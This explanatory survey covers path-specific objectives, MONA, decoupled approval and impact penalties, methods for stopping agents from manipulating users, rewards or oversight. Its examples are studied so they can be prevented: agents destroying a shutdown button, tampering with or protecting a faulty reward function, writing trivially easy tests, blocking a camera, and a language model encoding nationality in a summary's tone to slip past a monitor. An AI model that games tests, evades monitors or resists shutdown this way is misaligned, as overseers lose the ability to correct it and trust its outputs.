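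Ignoring a path can also remove an agent's incentive to avoid harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but makes users lose trust in the platform. Suppose a trusting user clicks 10 times a day on clickbait or 8 times on real news, but only 3 times a day on clickbait after losing trust. If one day of clickbait destroys that trust, ten days of clickbait get 37 clicks, while ten days of news get 80. An agent that maximises clicks over the whole period therefore has an incentive to avoid clickbait. If the designer treats trust as delicate and fixes it at its initial value, clickbait scores 100 and news 80. The agent will then choose clickbait every day, because the objective leaves out the damage to trust along with any gain from manipulating it.

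### Barging past a person

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two experiments. In the first, an agent in a simple simulated world tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can barge the person into the river to clear the path.

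A standard agent barges and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar and colleagues fixed the person's position at its present value. The short path then earns the agent nothing, even if it barges, so it takes the long path and gets 1. To check the behaviour of an agent that had never received a penalty for barging, they also computed what each agent would score with a penalty of 11. They acknowledge that in a case this simple, a designer could just have included that penalty in the reward.

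In another version, the path-specific agent had a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. The river was then the person's present position, and the agent took the short path.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average with barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
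| Path-specific, with random errors | Takes the long path, or the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The penalty lowered the last agent's average by 0.53, which implies that it barged into the person in about one run in twenty. An agent that took the long path even after an accident would have scored lower, and the person would still have been in the river. The last agent's average on the path-specific objective was 1 with or without the accidents, so training on that objective would not encourage more of them.

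The agent also has no incentive to repair the harm it causes. Even if it could pull the person out of the river, doing so would not raise its score, and the delay would let the ice cream melt.

### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

For the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has some probability of clicking on each article type. These probabilities are the users' preferences, which are the delicate state. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic. Clicking on it also makes them more loyal, so they visit more often.

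Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty as robust because they assumed that a platform may earn it by providing a good service. Someone worried about compulsive use might class loyalty as delicate instead. The causal graph does not settle this, as with the choice of department at Berkeley, and they call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best ones replace the worst. This gradually favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy, computing it with one of three replacements for users' actual preferences: their preferences at the start (the fixed state), the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations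 (the policy baseline), or preferences generated by a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step (the state baseline).

The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. The recommenders remained about as accurate, and loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended. Training time increased by less than 15 percent.

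Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations cause more, because they show users the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the 2020 study's method of repeatedly moving the recommenders between groups of users. It slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

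This experiment had no equivalent of the barging penalty. Farquhar and colleagues could measure how far users' preferences had moved but not whether the movement was bad, because they did not know what preferences the users ought to have. They also built the simulation on assumptions about how preferences respond to articles, so its results cannot establish how much a path-specific objective would achieve on a real platform. If the shift in political attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues found on X was a side effect of showing people posts they liked, a path-specific objective might not prevent it.

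### A later test on deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

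An ordinary agent learns to defend every time. Since most signallers are strong, the opponent does best to attack only those that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the path through the opponent's decision from the objective. This left only the point for acting according to its type, so the agent learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy. With these payoffs, the honest agent scores 1 point less than the ordinary agent in a tenth of the games.

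In the second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number without seeing it. The signaller gains if the bet is right, but in 10 percent of games it would gain more from one particular wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing because it can gain only through the other player's decision, and with that path removed, all policies score the same. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method prevents an agent from learning to deceive, but also from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate.

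They had more success with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception during training and adopts it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, their check covers every possible situation, which may be infeasible in larger problems, and shielding requires a safe policy to start from and a formal definition of deception. To shield users' opinions in the same way, a designer would have to define a harmful change of opinion, and opinions are treated as delicate because this is hard to do.

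## Earlier and related ways to make an agent ignore a route

The idea of rewarding an agent for its results while ignoring one route to them is older than path-specific objectives. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah into a rule for doing this. In one of her examples, an agent's reward comes from a computer program, and the agent should seek reward but gain nothing by rewriting the program.

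### A rule with the agent's own behaviour as the default

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel to ignore, $C$ the outcome and $U$ the utility of that outcome. The rule uses two probability distributions over actions, $d$ for how the agent behaves and $d'$ for an alternative it might consider:

$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)], \qquad A \sim d,\quad A' \sim d',\quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

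The channel responds to an action from $d$, and everything else responds to an action from $d'$. Behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher than $d$. Here the agent's own behaviour serves as the default action, whereas in a path-specific objective the designer picks the default. Taylor notes that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one optimal $d$.

Her test case is a game in which a human presses a shutdown button if the agent makes ten paperclips. The utility is the number of paperclips unless the human presses the button, in which case the utility rewards shutting down.

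| Action | Button ends up | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, let $p$ be the probability that the button is pressed. Shutting down at once scores $10p$ and making ten paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. If $p$ were below one half, making paperclips would score best, but an agent that always makes them always causes a press, so $p$ would be 1. If $p$ were above one half, shutting down would score best, but then nobody would press the button, so $p$ would be 0. So $p$ must be 0.5, and both actions score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The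 solution is therefore an even mixture of shutting down and making ten paperclips.

The actual utility of this mixture is 0. When the agent shuts down, the button is unpressed and there are no paperclips to count. When it makes paperclips, the human presses the button and the paperclips become worthless. The agent evaluates the mixture at 5 because the rule draws the state of the button independently of the action. In a quarter of the imagined cases the agent shuts down with the button pressed, and in another quarter it makes paperclips with the button unpressed. Each of these cases is worth 10, but neither can happen in the game.

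A fixed default would not help. If the designer chose "shut down at once" as the default, the agent would calculate as if the button were not pressed and make ten paperclips, expecting 10 and getting 0.

Taylor also describes a ten-step version, in which the agent can make one paperclip per step and the human presses the button once there are eight. After a press, each step that the agent spends shut down is worth 1. She proposes that the agent make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down, which she values at 5. This isn't optimal by the rule's own standard, because with an even chance of a press after step eight, the agent could make eight paperclips, look at the button, and shut down only if the human had pressed it. That scores 10 without a press and 2 with one, an average of 6. A mixture that does satisfy the rule follows this policy with probability 5/9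 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. The agent values it at about 5.6, and its actual utility is about 1.1.

### Warning signs

The rule can also make an agent ignore signs that a shutdown is coming. Suppose someone will press the button if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed and nothing otherwise, while a staple is worth 2 if the button isn't pressed and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 2.5. But the rule draws the button's state afresh, so a paperclip scores 1.5 and a staple scores 1 whatever the coin shows. The agent therefore always makes a paperclip and averages 1.5.

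The designer wanted only to stop the agent from seeking influence over the button, and the agent does not affect the coin. The instruction to ignore the route through the button was therefore not meant to make the agent ignore the coin, even though the coin matters only through that route. An agent that sees its operators preparing to shut it down should be able to start limiting the damage.

A path-specific objective handles the coin correctly because it uses the same noise for the default action as for the action under consideration. The coin lands the same way in both calculations, so the agent makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. However, the designer then needs a nested counterfactual for each case, whereas Taylor's independent draws require only the results of interventions, which experiments can supply.

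Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. With $e$ for the evidence so far, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_b P(b \mid e)\; E[U(C) \mid a, b, e]$$

An ordinary agent would use $P(b \mid a, e)$, and dropping $a$ makes the channel independent of the action. But calculating $P(b \mid e)$ requires an assumption about how the agent acts, so the rule needs a second distribution over actions, which the agent doesn't optimise. Taylor objected that this distribution may be unrealistic. If it consists of random actions, which give humans no reason to press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody has pressed it and won't check. Updating on evidence helps with the coin, but Taylor worried that it is unstable, because an agent that treats the button as independent of its actions may want to modify itself to keep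 its present estimate.

A comment three years later described another failure. The agent could enter a lottery and press the button unless it wins, so the button stays unpressed only when the agent has won. Armstrong's formula conditions on the button's state, so it values the unpressed case as a win but still weights that case by the old probability of an unpressed button. Taylor's rule avoids this because $do(B)$ sets the button without changing the odds of the lottery.

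### Freezing a model of the user

For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues proposed replacing actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. This replaces the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the system's utility with one from the original opinions.

Whether it works depends on where the model comes from. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers commonly train such a model on past clicks, so its predictions reflect how people reacted to the posts they saw. Ana, for example, clicks on twice as many political posts after they have strengthened her opinions. If the training data come from people like her whose opinions had already changed, the model may predict the higher number of clicks. The recommender will then show her political posts, even though nothing in the diagram connects her later opinions to its utility.

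### Protecting the reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) consider agents that can alter the program that computes their reward. Their example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. It is corrected when the agent walks past the user, but the agent can also change the reward for either object by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

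In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it replaces $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ with $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$. This cuts the direct route from a changed reward function to reward, but an indirect route remains, because a changed reward function will change what the agent does later and so how many rocks it collects. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, keeps its faulty reward function and gathers rocks. To cut this route as well, the designer can have the agent plan as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, and it eventually gathers diamonds.

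Counterfactual rewards instead replace the reward function with the one that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. In the example, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there, so the agent works out that it would have been rewarded for diamonds and collects them. It can therefore plan for corrections but gains nothing by resisting them. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It also has an incentive to find out what the counterfactual reward function is, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully.

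### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces decoupled approval, which changes how the agent is trained. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a human supervisor to rate the other, and training adjusts the policy using only that rating.

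Suppose that one action adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. In ordinary training that action collects the extra 10 itself, so the agent learns to repeat it. With decoupling, the 10 goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. In symbols, if $k$ is the action in the query, $\delta(s,k)$ its true rating and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the state the agent has reached, the average update is

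$$E[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could corrupt their feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. The approval ratings came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards.

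| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval agents in the table used the policy-gradient method. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Much of the improvement over ordinary training came from optimising approval one step at a time, before any decoupling. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. It fails if taking an action can raise that action's ratings more than others, for example by persuading the supervisor that the action was a good idea.

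### Swapping users between recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learning algorithm can detect. A recommender that is trained only on the next click may never learn that driving away unpredictable users increases its later success. But copying the most successful recommenders, as their simulation does, selects for recommenders that drive those users away. Their remedy, context swapping, moves the recommenders between groups of users, so that each one mostly serves users whom other recommenders have influenced. This weakens the route from a recommender's posts to its own later success but doesn't remove it, because each recommender returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps.

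### Whether these are all special cases

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt present path-specific objectives as a generalisation of all these proposals, including Taylor's. Each proposal replaces the value passed along an unwanted route, but some fit their 2022 definition better than others.

| Design | What replaces the agent's influence | Fit with a path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | The channel's response to the agent's own usual behaviour | Partial: independent draws instead of shared noise |
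| Frozen preference model | The user's original opinions | Good, if the model captures them |
| Current reward function | The present reward function | Good only if the agent also ignores changes to its later actions |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function under a safe policy | Close, but an incentive to gather information remains |
| Decoupled approval | A rating of an independently drawn action | Partial: the default is the policy in training |
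| Context swapping | Users whom other recommenders have influenced | Loose: the route is only weaker |

The agent that protects its faulty reward function is a clear counterexample. It has a control incentive on the reward function, which a path-specific objective would remove by treating the reward function as delicate. Decoupled approval violates Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's condition that the replacement value must not depend on the policy in training. Uesato and colleagues could still prove convergence for one of their algorithms, because adding the same amount to every rating never changes which action is best. Taylor's agent ends up with a mixture because the shutdown button does change which action is best.

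Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge several of the differences, including the weakness of context swapping. Their claim correctly describes what the designs have in common, but a proof about path-specific objectives doesn't automatically apply to each design.

### Cutting off the future

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", selects the routes an agent ignores by time instead of by variable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired plan whose steps produce that reward only in combination.

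An ordinary agent chooses its action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise the reward for that step plus all expected later rewards. A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

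The paper's theorem is that a MONA agent has a control incentive only on the current step's state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has one on those of later steps. The proof uses the graphical test from causal influence diagrams. Later rewards don't count towards the utility of the current decision, so no path runs from the action through a later state to that utility. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

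Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It got a reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and a larger reward if its code passed them. Over ten runs, it learned from ordinary training to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward and better code.

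In the loan task, the model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The task was designed so that the right answer matched nationality in every case and the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For an applicant earning \$61,468 and spending \$61,113, the summary was more critical if she was English than if she was Welsh. The average monitor penalty was below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. A fairness researcher would call the ordinary agent's reliance on nationality an effect along the path through the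 summary. MONA removed this effect without anyone having to identify the path, because the reward for the decision no longer shaped the summary.

In the last setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published results for a neural-network agent. In those results, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5 percent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

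These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the approval now included the outcome. Heath tried replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned estimate. The best such agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, as the agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Since the agent had barely learned to push boxes, its failure to block the camera is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

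### What a cut in time protects, and what it costs

MONA does not need a list of delicate variables, a default action or an estimate of how opinions would have developed, but it offers no protection within a single step. In Holtman's example of cat and panda posts, if the whole list of five posts counts as one step, a MONA agent rewarded for clicks will choose pandas and change the user's opinion of them. If each post is a separate step and the overseer adds no approval, the agent will begin with a cat post, which is more likely to get the first click. A path-specific objective favours cats in both cases.

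The two methods also differ in how they treat influence that someone might want. Unlike a path-specific tutor, a MONA tutor can get credit for awakening a student's interest if the overseer expects a lesson to have that effect and approves.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent passes up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at first but proved brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory, MONA loses no performance if the approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects the future value under an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert.

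Designers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was noisy, but eventually the agent went back to blocking the camera. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward. In one example constructed in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of the likely loss in performance, and because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

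## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

The proofs for path-specific objectives and for MONA, both by Farquhar and colleagues, rule out certain control incentives. Neither proof limits how much the agent actually changes. To conclude that users' opinions are safe, a designer has to reason roughly like this:

1. The agent gains nothing by changing users' opinions.
2. Any change it causes is therefore a side effect of something else it does.
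3. Side effects of that kind are unlikely to harm users' opinions.
4. The agent is therefore unlikely to harm them.

The proofs support only step 1. Step 3 is the stability assumption. It concerns how people respond to posts, so no fact about the agent's objective can establish it.

Path-specific objectives suit systems that can withstand accidents but not attacks. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also draw on a distinction from computer security. Making people type out a command before they delete a software project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password guards against both.

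### Why stability is hard to establish

A single example can show that a state is not stable, but proving that it is stable would mean checking every way an agent might behave. No delicate state is stable under all behaviour, because some deliberate actions harm it by definition. Stability can hold at most for what an agent would do without an incentive to influence the state, and Farquhar and colleagues call it "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

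Their counterexample is a user for whom the most interesting content, given her present views, would also radicalise her. Suppose five of a platform's 100 posts would have this effect. A recommender that picks posts at random would show her one of these 5 percent of the time. If she finds those five the most interesting, a recommender that maximises clicks with her views held fixed will show her only those. This recommender has no control incentive on her views, but it radicalises her as much as one that does.

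A trial with random posts is much like fumbling with a puzzle box, and it might have suggested that this user's views were stable. But a trained recommender searches for whatever scores best, and it can find the same harmful posts again and again if they happen to score well.

Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences. But preferences that withstand rival campaigns may still shift under a recommender, because the campaigns pull voters in different directions, whereas one recommender can push millions of people the same way. In the experiment on X, the algorithmic feed moved political attitudes but not party allegiance, which fits the idea that stability comes in degrees.

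### The longsword and the mace

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that removing an incentive can fail even worse than this. Their example is a mobile game whose operator wants players to buy expensive items. One trick, described in a US patent filing, is to match a newcomer against a stronger player who has such an item. The newcomer loses, decides that the item was the reason, and buys it.

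To remove the trick, the designer scores each match by what the newcomer would buy if their ranking of the weapons had stayed the same. This is a path-specific objective with the ranking as the delicate state.

In the version where this works, the opponent carries either a longsword or the much more expensive Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The two are equally good, and the newcomer knows it at the start. Losing to the flashy sword makes the newcomer overrate it, but either defeat teaches the same skill, which is how to use a sword. With the ranking held fixed, the agent predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. It gains nothing from choosing the flashy opponent. (It loses nothing either, so it might still choose that opponent.)

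Now replace the flashy sword with a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom, which is again no better than the longsword. People use a mace differently from a sword, so the match now changes the newcomer's skill as well as their ranking. With invented prices of \$5 for the longsword and \$20 for the mace, the possibilities are these:

| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's skill | Newcomer's ranking | Spending |
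|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | \$5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | \$20 |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

The objective depends on the last row, but the agent could arrange a million matches without observing that case. In one model that fits all the data, people buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one if they rank two equally, so the missing entry is \$5 and the mace brings no advantage. In another model that fits, people buy the weapon they know how to use, so the missing entry is \$20 and the agent sends every newcomer to face the mace, just as it would without the safeguard.

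Anything in between fits too. Let $r$ be 1 if the newcomer ranks the mace on top and $k$ be 1 if they have learned to use it, with both 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the weight of the ranking:

$$\text{spending} = 5 + 15\,[\,w r + (1-w)k\,]$$

In every real match $r$ equals $k$, so $w$ does not affect the predictions. With $r$ held at 0, the mace scores $15(1-w)$ dollars more than the longsword, a difference of anywhere from \$0 to \$15 depending on $w$.

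This does not contradict the theorem, because the objective gives no credit for spending that comes about through the ranking. But skill changes whenever the ranking does, so the agent's model can attribute the same spending to skill. In mediation analysis, this lack of independent variation is a failure of positivity.

A few unusual players might supply the missing combination of skill and ranking, but they could also mislead the agent. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are, so their ranking never changes, but who buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its plans for all players on one artist's taste. A designer could instead deliberately create the combination, for example by teaching some newcomers to use a mace in a tutorial with no opponent, though this would help only if the tutorial didn't change their ranking.

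Koen Holtman suggested treating skill as delicate too. That solves the problem here, but any other variable that changes along with the ranking could cause the same problem. Each variable the designer treats as delicate leaves the agent fewer ways to do its job, and Holtman remarks that eventually it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

### What the criterion was meant to capture

Carey and colleagues called the incentive a "control incentive" when they first defined it in 2020. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed with Armstrong and Gorman that an agent can still influence a variable that lacks this incentive, especially if the variable is correlated with utility. He replied that the criterion concerns instrumental goals, since controlling a variable can be a means to more utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive"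 in their 2021 paper to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects. If the protected variable shares information with another variable, the agent can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the protected one, which is what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

Everitt is right about what the theorem establishes, and the new name makes that clearer, but Armstrong's distinction matters to a designer. In the earlier example, the posts that radicalise a user happen to be the ones she finds interesting, and on another platform they might not be. By contrast, the matchmaker that credits skill chooses opponents by how much extra money their weapons bring in, just as a deliberate manipulator would. Farquhar and colleagues treat the problem as related to stability. If so, a stable state must withstand both accidents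 and an agent that is optimising something closely correlated with that state.

### Proxies for race and proxies for opinion

A lender that deletes race from its data but keeps applicants' ZIP codes has a similar problem. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, a 2017 paper, defines a proxy as a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that we think should not affect the prediction. In practice, it would also be clearly correlated with the attribute. A predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination based on $P$ if setting $P$ to different values makes no difference to it:

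$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

Leaving the proxy out of the inputs removes its influence on the decision if no directed path leads from it to the remaining inputs. Like the guarantee about incentives, this one covers only the variable being tested. A lender that drops ZIP codes can still use first names, which also carry information about race. Since ZIP codes don't influence first names, the lender passes the test for ZIP codes, much as the matchmaker has no incentive to change rankings even though it profits from skill.

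Forbidding the use of every variable correlated with race would go too far. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that many variables have at least a weak correlation with race, including a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. A doctor who uses that test to predict sickle cell anaemia is plainly not using it as a stand-in for race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses a narrower definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which a proxy predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic is causally linked to that outcome, perhaps through an unmeasured factor. If the variable's correlation with the protected characteristic is a coincidence, Prince and Schwarcz class its use as a more general form of indirect discrimination.

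The same question applies to the game. If players buy what they know how to use, then skill, like the genetic test, predicts spending in its own right. A designer who doesn't mind the agent teaching players has no reason to object to the score, although the ranking still changes. If players buy what they overrate, skill predicts spending only because the ranking changes with it, so skill is a proxy in much the sense that worries fairness researchers. The agent's data fit both explanations equally well.

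The comparison fails because the decisions have different effects. A loan decision doesn't change anyone's race. It is wrong when it uses information about race, so withholding that information can help. A recommender or matchmaker does harm by changing the protected variable, and it can do this without observing that variable. For example, a matchmaker that knows nothing about a newcomer could still send them to face the mace.

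The evidence differs as well. A lender's records usually include people of different races who live in the same ZIP code, so an auditor can compare them. The game's records include no one with a mace player's skill and the original ranking, because a single action by the agent changes both. The records become even less varied as the agent settles on one kind of opponent.

### Penalising the change itself

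If side effects are the worry, a designer can penalise them directly. Impact measures do this by comparing the world with a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{spec}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{spec}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

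The choice of baseline creates incentives of its own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is still there, the agent takes the dish off the belt so that the diner can't eat it. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent rescues the vase for the reward and then puts it back on the belt to break.

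They recommended using as the baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a fault in this baseline too. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

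Each fault has a likely counterpart in a recommender with a penalty on changes in its users' interests or beliefs:

| Baseline | What the grid-world agent does | What a recommender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Keeps the sushi from the diner | Steers a user away from an interest she got from a friend |
| No action since the start | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Collects clicks from a new interest, then tries to undo it |
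| No action at the latest step | Leaves the door open | Shows a false rumour and never bothers with the correction |

Suppose a friend has interested a user in astronomy. Posts about astronomy would get 60 clicks and sustain that interest, while posts about cooking, her old hobby, would get 50 and let the new interest fade. An objective that uses her original interests as the baseline and subtracts 20 for a lasting new one scores astronomy at 40 and cooking at 50, so the recommender shows cooking and she loses interest in astronomy. A path-specific objective that takes her present interests as given scores the topics at 60 and 50, so it favours astronomy.

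Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a formal test for this fault. An interference incentive exists if, with the task reward switched off, some policy collects more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. Here the incentive exists because, with the reward for clicks switched off, the agent still collects more of the extra reward by steering the user back to cookery than by leaving her alone. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks, but counts only tasks that would also have been achievable under the baseline policy. They proved that this method creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment, but a person's tastes are not deterministic.

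An experiment in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) produced a result similar to the astronomy case. Agents trained in a grid world where some patterns stay still and others keep changing at random. An impact penalty made the agents more harmful to the changing patterns, because destroying newly formed ones brought the world closer to its starting state.

Penalties can still do a lot of good. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, researchers trained recommenders on simulated users, with and without a penalty on preference shifts, and scored the recommendations by three sets of preferences:

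| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender led users to like what it showed them, although those recommendations were worth nothing by the users' original preferences. The penalty reduced the score based on final preferences by about 30 percent and greatly improved the other two scores. These figures come from training with the simulation's true user dynamics, but training on an estimated model of the users gave a similar pattern.

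Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing may be unsafe, for instance if the agent is driving a car on a motorway. They add that if ordinary actions have large, unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real harm. A recommender could easily face this dilemma, because almost any post worth reading changes its reader a little.

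### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis gives a name to the influence that control incentives leave out. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable $W$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ more than a distance $c$ from its baseline value in at least one case $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta\big(W_\pi(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

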